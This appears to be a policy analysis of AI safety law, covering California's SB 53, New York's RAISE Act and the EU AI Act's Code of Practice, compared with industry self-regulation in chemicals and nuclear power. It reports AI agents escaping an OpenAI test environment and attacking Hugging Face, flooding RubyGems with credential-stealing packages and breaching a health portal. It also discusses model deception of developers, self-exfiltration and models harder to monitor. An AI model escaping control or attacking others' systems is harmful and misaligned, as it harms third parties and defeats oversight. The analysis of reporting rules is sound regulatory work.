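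SB 53 seems to have changed how OpenAI defended itself. Google had answered the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro with little more than a denial, whereas OpenAI argued about the text of its framework and declared itself "confident in our compliance" with the law. OpenAI had also included its explanation in the safety report before the accusation, which suggests that someone at the company had anticipated the problem. This is modest evidence of the law's effect, since OpenAI might have defended itself the same way without it.

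The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. About a week later, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building in-house AI expertise. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December, so nobody with authority has ruled on what OpenAI's framework required. Bonta sued OpenAI in November over a different episode.

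### The Hugging Face break-in and the definition of an incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

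OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. The state took the view that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the wording of each explains a good deal:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the break-in compares |
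| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the scale required: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
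| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The phrase "causing death or bodily injury" mattered most, because without it the third item would have described the incident almost perfectly. The drafters had foreseen this type of event. Their definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but they excluded events like this one by requiring harm on a catastrophic scale.

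The fourth item was the most likely to apply because it requires no injury. But the agents may have exploited weaknesses in the test environment without deceiving anyone, and the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. A cautious company would have reported the incident anyway, but there were also respectable arguments for not reporting it.

The definition undermines the law's stated purpose of promptly informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Under most of this definition, the state learns of a loss of control only after someone is hurt. An escape that hurts nobody is the most useful warning, because there is still time to act on it. The Office of Emergency Services can't fix this by interpretation, because the act gives it no power to widen the definition.

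SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the break-in. It would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had asked for. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

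In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. It wanted the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company proposed that the law cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

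In OpenAI's wording, the word "could" would do more good than the extension to models in training. The present definition does not limit incidents to released models, and the state's reporting form must already cover whether an incident involved internal use. The injury requirement is what excluded the break-in, and OpenAI's wording removes it. But that wording is still narrow. It would miss an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any confidential files. It would also miss an attack on the developer's own systems, which the state's complaint alleges OpenAI's agents also carried out, gaining administrator access to critical infrastructure.

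### A lawsuit under older and vaguer laws

In September, Bonta's office began investigating the break-in, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

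The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

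The two older laws are very imprecise. California's unfair competition statute prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is roughly anything that interferes with health, comfort or property for a considerable number of people. Neither was drafted with AI agents in mind. They rate [O,-,D], yet they gave the attorney general a case, while SB 53, which is newer and more precise, did not even get him a report. They also offer a stronger remedy, because a court can order a company to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

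OpenAI can fairly complain that neither law specified in advance how secure a test environment has to be. But later companies will be able to read the judgment.

SB 53 may apply to the break-in even if OpenAI had no incident to report. If OpenAI didn't carry out monitoring that its published framework promised, it failed to comply with that framework. The state would need internal records to prove this, and they have been hard to get. The California Department of Justice complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If an attorney general with subpoena powers gets so little, the emergency office, which receives only summaries, is unlikely to discover a breach on its own.

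### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

Kaplan's count may differ from the statutory count. Under SB 53, the total includes computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The count for any later version built on it includes that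 total, so a developer that counted only the newest stage of training would undercount.

Other computing probably doesn't count toward the threshold. The text doesn't mention the operations a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one, or those that went into abandoned experiments. It also doesn't cover the computing a finished model uses when it works on a problem for hours. Yet all of these can make a model more capable.

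If Kaplan's figures hold on the statutory count, Anthropic remains covered, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and "most" implies that Anthropic has at least one. But nearly all the duties apply model by model. The framework has to cover the company's frontier models, and only frontier models need transparency reports. Reporting incidents that involve other models is "encouraged, but not required". The law's main requirements could therefore cover an older, weaker Claude model but not one that leads the world in some dangerous ability. Anthropic may well publish the same documents for both, but it would be doing so voluntarily for the exempt model.

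The whistleblower provisions are broader. They refer to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a serious danger from a model below the threshold even if the company has no duty to report it.

Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with just over 10^26 operations today would need about 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. The legislature expected something like this, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models at the frontier. The department cannot change the definitions itself; the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

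The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict fairly well whether they will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders had probably been treating some exempt models as covered. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the figure. The simplest fix would be to apply the duties to every new model that a large frontier developer releases above a much lower compute threshold. That would add paperwork for smaller models, but these developers have revenues of more than $500 million.

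### Implementation, New York and Illinois

The fullest study of how California is carrying out the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It considers several basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

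Their description is more generous to the statute than ARI's, because the text includes the trust but omits most of the verification. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties make them well informed, but also make the weaknesses they list stronger evidence than their praise.

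The public has had little evidence for judging SB 53's effect. Incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office and the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year, but only from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Published frameworks are not much evidence of an effect either, because the legislature noted that the major developers already had them.

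Ziosi and colleagues name New York and Illinois as states that have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, has the same [O,p,D] profile as SB 53 on paper, but its delegation is stronger in practice. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. These public reports raise monitoring from low to moderate, whereas California's summaries stay confidential. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. These two changes make the law stricter without altering its profile. Illinois and any other state that borrows California's definitions will need to decide whether to keep the bodily injury requirement and the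 10^26 threshold, which together would exclude many of the events and models the laws are meant to cover.

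## The EU AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's statute and leaves developers less freedom to decide what their safety frameworks must achieve. It imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause harm on a scale that affects the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act probably covers many of the Claude models that California's law might miss. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold and can adjust the threshold without a new law.

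The Act describes these duties in very general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one detailed way to meet them, and companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission's AI Office supervises both signatories and non-signatories.

### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
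- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and none has an escape clause. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, what security is adequate or how much risk is too much.

The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail that the Act leaves open. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months and finished in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to systemic-risk models.

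| Instrument | Profile | What fixes the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 55 alone | [O,-,D] | Unconditional duties in broad terms; the Commission enforces them and the EU's courts can review its decisions |
| The Code alone | [-,p,d] | Nobody has to sign; exact steps and deadlines, but open judgements about risk; the AI Office receives detailed reports |
| Both together, for a signatory | [O,p,D] | The Act supplies the duty and the penalties, and the Code supplies much of the detail |

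The Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has approved the Code of Practice. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Code and the Commission's guidelines are together the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust" in return. If a signatory skips a step in the Code, the AI Office therefore has a specific reason to suspect a breach of the Act.

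The opening section of the *Code of Practice*, reproduced in Zacherl (2025), says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A company that departs from one measure hasn't necessarily broken Article 55 either, because it might have managed the risk just as well in another way. But a company can't escape its legal duty by withdrawing its signature from the Code.

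### From "assess and mitigate" to a decision about release

Article 55 requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, shows how the drafters turned that phrase into a sequence of steps:

| Step | What the Code adds | What the company still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
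| Write a framework | It must be "state-of-the-art", go to the AI Office, and be final at least two weeks before release | Which methods count as state of the art |
| Identify risks | Cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, with scenarios for each | Which other risks are serious enough to include |
| Analyse them | Run tests, model how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release | Which tests to use and how much weight to give them |
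| Set limits | Define measurable risk tiers and justify them in writing | Where each tier begins and which safeguards it requires |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Report | Send the AI Office a Model Report before release | How much detail is proportionate to the risk |

"State of the art" is open to interpretation, but it also makes the requirement stricter as methods improve. A test that was among the best in 2025 might not satisfy the Code two years later. According to the Code, signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the leading developers employ many of the people who define the state of the art. If these developers all abandoned an expensive safeguard, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that a competent company must have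 it.

Companies have more freedom over the risk tiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use different thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and the Code doesn't require the thresholds to match. Two companies could test equally capable models, apply their own tiers honestly and reach opposite conclusions about release. However, each company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can object that they fail to meet Article 55. No California agency has comparable power over the content of a framework.

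The Code also limits what a company can achieve by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic signed it in 2025, before it dropped its promise to pause. As a signatory, it remains committed to going ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable, and it can't remove that commitment from the Code on its own. It can still revise its criteria for what is acceptable, but it would have to record the change and its reasons, and the revised framework would still have to be state of the art. A signatory therefore can't lawfully weaken its framework just by announcing the change, whereas in California it could.

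The Code gives outside evaluators a firmer role than the Accord does. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a genuine search finds no suitable evaluator. The company still selects the evaluator, but the results go to a public authority that can order its own evaluation.

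### Who signed and what the others must do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code when the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

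Meta refused to sign the Code, yet a year later its chief executive helped write the White House Accord. Both texts are voluntary, but only the Code affects how a regulator judges compliance with a binding law.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but it has to show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that rejected it, because they may have to explain every significant difference between their approach and the Code's.

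The voluntary Code is a fair arrangement if, in practice, the AI Office accepts other ways of complying with the Act. If the office treated every departure from the Code as a breach, the Code would become compulsory without the legislature having passed it. The Code states that companies should get credit for finding a more efficient method that is equally safe.

### The AI Office's powers and its record so far

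The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for systemic-risk models therefore did not change, though a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

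The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company that breaks a duty, misleads the Commission, ignores its requests or refuses it access to a model.

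Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access to a model, how the Commission appoints experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The American export controls of June 2026 stopped releases faster, but the companies had no published procedure of this kind to rely on.

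By early December the AI Office had used only the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

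The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to press reports summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

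On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced any formal proceedings, fines or restrictions on a model under these rules.

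Four months is too short to judge enforcement, but the requests already go further than a voluntary pledge could, because a company that gives the Commission an incomplete answer risks a fine. It is less certain that the AI Office can check the answers. Agence Europe reported before the enforcement powers began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calling for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

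The AI Office has some other sources of information. It has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These sources could reveal a missing test or a concealed incident, but they depend on someone coming forward.

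### What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report serious incidents is a good test of the European approach, because companies have to apply broad wording to unexpected events within days. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
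- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI attributes the problem with this list to the Act's history. Legislators first wrote the law for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for the underlying models but kept the old definition of a serious incident. That definition fits a medical device that injures a patient much better than a model that breaks into a computer network, because a break-in may injure nobody and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Under a literal reading of the definition, the attack on Hugging Face would not have been reportable.

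Two non-binding texts correct for this. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, because of what they imply for the provider's other duties. Under the Code, signatories should submit a first report within five days if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to such a breach. LawAI argues that both texts cover attacks *by* a model as well as attacks *on* one, noting that the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

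OpenAI, a signatory, reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although California's law apparently didn't require a report to the state. LawAI describes two other incidents that make it doubtful that the European rule works, despite OpenAI's report.

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Under the Act's literal definition, it could argue that nobody was injured and nothing physical was damaged. Under the Code, whether it had to report depends on what "serious" and "breach" mean. If the attempts to steal credentials failed, a company could say there was an attack but no breach, while a regulator might reply that hundreds of hostile packages in a public registry were serious enough.

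The second incident was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI has not said whether it reported this one. It is easier to call a breach than the first incident, but its location raises the question of whether Article 55 applies. The article concerns risks "at Union level", so a company could argue that an intrusion in Australia is a matter for Australia. But a model sold in Europe that can break into an Australian health service can probably do the same in Europe, and the AI Office would want to know before that happens.

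LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing report on the RubyGems incident. This is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI might also have judged the incident minor or wanted to avoid attention. Both incidents happened before August 2026, while the duty to report applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. If a similar incident went unreported now, that would be better evidence that the definition itself is at fault.

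It is also unclear whether the Act applies before a model is on the market. The Act exempts research and generally doesn't cover testing and development before release. Lawyers cited this exemption in October when they questioned whether the Commission could act over the summer's incidents. Others argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait until its launch. The Code's measures apply along "the entire model lifecycle", which supports the broader view, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of a statute.

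LawAI argues that the Act probably covered the Hugging Face incident because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly released while the incident was under way. If so, OpenAI's report also had to cover the internal model that did most of the damage. This reasoning would not apply to an attack carried out entirely by unreleased models, which might therefore go unreported.

LawAI recommends that the AI Office confirm in its guidelines that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and that near misses do too if they show a material increase in risk. It also wants reporting extended to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the current Act allows this. To encourage candour, it suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, much as aviation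 protects people who report mistakes from some penalties. The Code already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission's probable investigations of two companies that disclosed their incidents may weaken that reassurance.

### The objection about burden and vagueness

Industry has criticised the European rules as both too heavy and too vague. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission in July 2025 to delay parts of the Act by two years. DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism that the Act's definition of an incident leaves many terms undefined or vaguely described.

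These complaints are hard to address together because more detailed requirements reduce uncertainty but add to the burden. To limit both problems, the Code specifies the steps of risk management but leaves the choice of methods open.

The drafters argue that this flexibility is needed because AI develops too quickly for fixed methods. Under the Code, measures are to be interpreted in light of their purpose, so that a company can't rely on a gap nobody foresaw. In their statement on the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review the text regularly, perhaps every two years, to make the rules more predictable for companies. They would allow emergency changes only in very rare cases.

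The drafters also tried to limit the burden by writing the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies, all at the frontier, would have to follow it. But they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most capable, which is the opposite of California's problem. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and suggested considering capabilities as well as computing power.

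The objection about vagueness is weakest where companies benefit from the vagueness. A developer that sets its own risk tiers has little reason to complain that nobody set them for it, provided that the AI Office explains its reasons when it rejects them. The objection is much stronger for incident reports, because a company has only a few days to decide, the binding definition was written for other products, and the wider reading comes from texts that don't bind a court. The Commission could quickly clarify its own position by amending the guidelines, but a company that disagreed could still argue before the EU's courts that the legislators never required it to report an attack like the one on RubyGems.

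## Voluntary rules with and without outside assessors in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the deadline for hiring auditors under the 2026 White House Accord has not yet passed. But other industries have decades of experience with voluntary rules. American chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, and American nuclear utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the accident at Three Mile Island. Governments in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) jointly wrote recommendations against money laundering. None of these rules had legal force when they began, and they differed mainly in what they let outsiders do.

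### Responsible Care without outside checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

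The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that the codes set standards for companies' practices but not for their results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's profile is [-,p,-], the same as that of the White House and Seoul commitments.

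Unlike most AI pledges, Responsible Care covered something outsiders could measure. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care at any time, and they owned about a third of the plants.

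King and Lenox adjusted each plant's releases for toxicity and plant size, because plants differ too much in size and in what they make for a simple comparison of tonnes to be reliable. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the thresholds at which federal rules require emergency action after an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, so one pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

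Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company or plant only with itself over time. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, though they were more confident that it did no good.

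Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. After 1990, improvement sped up among companies outside Responsible Care but not among its members. A member could still truthfully have said that its pollution had fallen since it joined. Lenox told a student newspaper that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

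The study did not resolve the problem that companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, they will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make joining more attractive to the whole company, but would not in itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner.

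They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The size of that estimate is less certain than its sign. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no effect on average and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis. In the draft's unadjusted figures, air pollution relative to plant size even fell faster among members (11.8 percent a year) than among non-members (2.6 percent). The conclusion therefore depends on the correction for who joined, which assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one of its plants to another, as Dow might well do. Still, neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on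 average, and King and Lenox didn't either.

The evidence on accidents, by contrast, favours the programme. In a companion study of 2,963 plants over the same years, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates cover a period before the programme had any outside certification.

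The difference probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. King and Lenox had suggested that a voluntary programme could spread good practice where the practice is also profitable. Companies that meet to discuss valves and pressure alarms may use what they learned without being forced to. An AI company has a similar interest in protecting its model weights from theft, but a weaker one in preventing harm that falls entirely on strangers.

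### What certification added

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify its members. Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the association, cited a new security programme "with third-party verification" when he answered the critical findings in the Duke Chronicle that year. Certification became mandatory in 2005 and raised Responsible Care's profile to [-,p,d], because outside firms now visited company headquarters and a sample of plants, and the association published which members had passed.

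*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, it found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement. This explanation is less plausible for the emissions result, because every plant in the sample had emissions to reduce.

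The auditors checked whether a company had a management system with goals, procedures and reviews, but not whether it had reduced its chemical releases. Certification therefore made companies' accounts of their procedures more reliable, but the problem was their releases. For example, a plant could pass the audit if it set a goal of cutting its releases of a solvent by 1 percent, assigned a manager, recorded the result and held a yearly review. A plant that cut its releases of the same solvent by half but kept poor records might fail.

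Responsible Care did benefit the companies. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied how far an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. They found that this harm grew after the industry's crisis and shrank after the programme began. A shared reputation had given companies a strong reason to act together, but it rewarded them for looking safer as well as for being safer. King and Lenox warned that membership could be a "smoke screen" that makes a careless company look like a careful one as long as outsiders can't tell them apart.

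### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

The nuclear utilities had the same motive. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government regulation, and the utilities founded INPO that December.

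*Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO because the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which published it, wanted the oil industry to build something similar. INPO inspected every nuclear site about every two years with a team of around 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and assessed maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. The utility had to answer each criticism with a plan, and inspectors later checked whether the plan had worked.

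INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

These grades are never made public, but they are shared with the people who can hurt a badly run utility. Once a year INPO's president met the chief executives of all the utilities in a closed room and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

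The grades also affected the cost of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's offices, and it charged less to insure plants with better grades. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or show it had equivalent oversight, though no utility had ever tried to show this. INPO can suspend a member, and it says in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that suspension could limit the utility's ability to get insurance. By then, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

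The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them separately from INPO and can close them. INPO doesn't routinely send the reports to the NRC, but encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a plant to report, it must make sure the NRC hears of it.

INPO's most famous case shows how much it needed the regulator. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on duty. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. The plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to in 1987. The company then proposed a recovery plan, which a panel INPO convened condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO supplied much of the knowledge and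 the pressure on management, but these were not enough in the more than two years before the NRC's order.

INPO's profile is [-,p,d]. Its standards are deliberately broad statements of good performance, with more detailed criteria beneath them, because it does not want plants to work through a checklist. Confidential monitoring normally rates low on delegation, but INPO rates a small *d* because the insurer, the other chief executives and, in serious cases, the regulator can all act on what it finds. If an auditor reports only to a company's own board, no outside party can act on the findings.

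### Whether INPO made plants safer

According to INPO's own figures, the typical American plant of the early 1980s ran at 63 percent of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant ran at more than 91 percent of capacity, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

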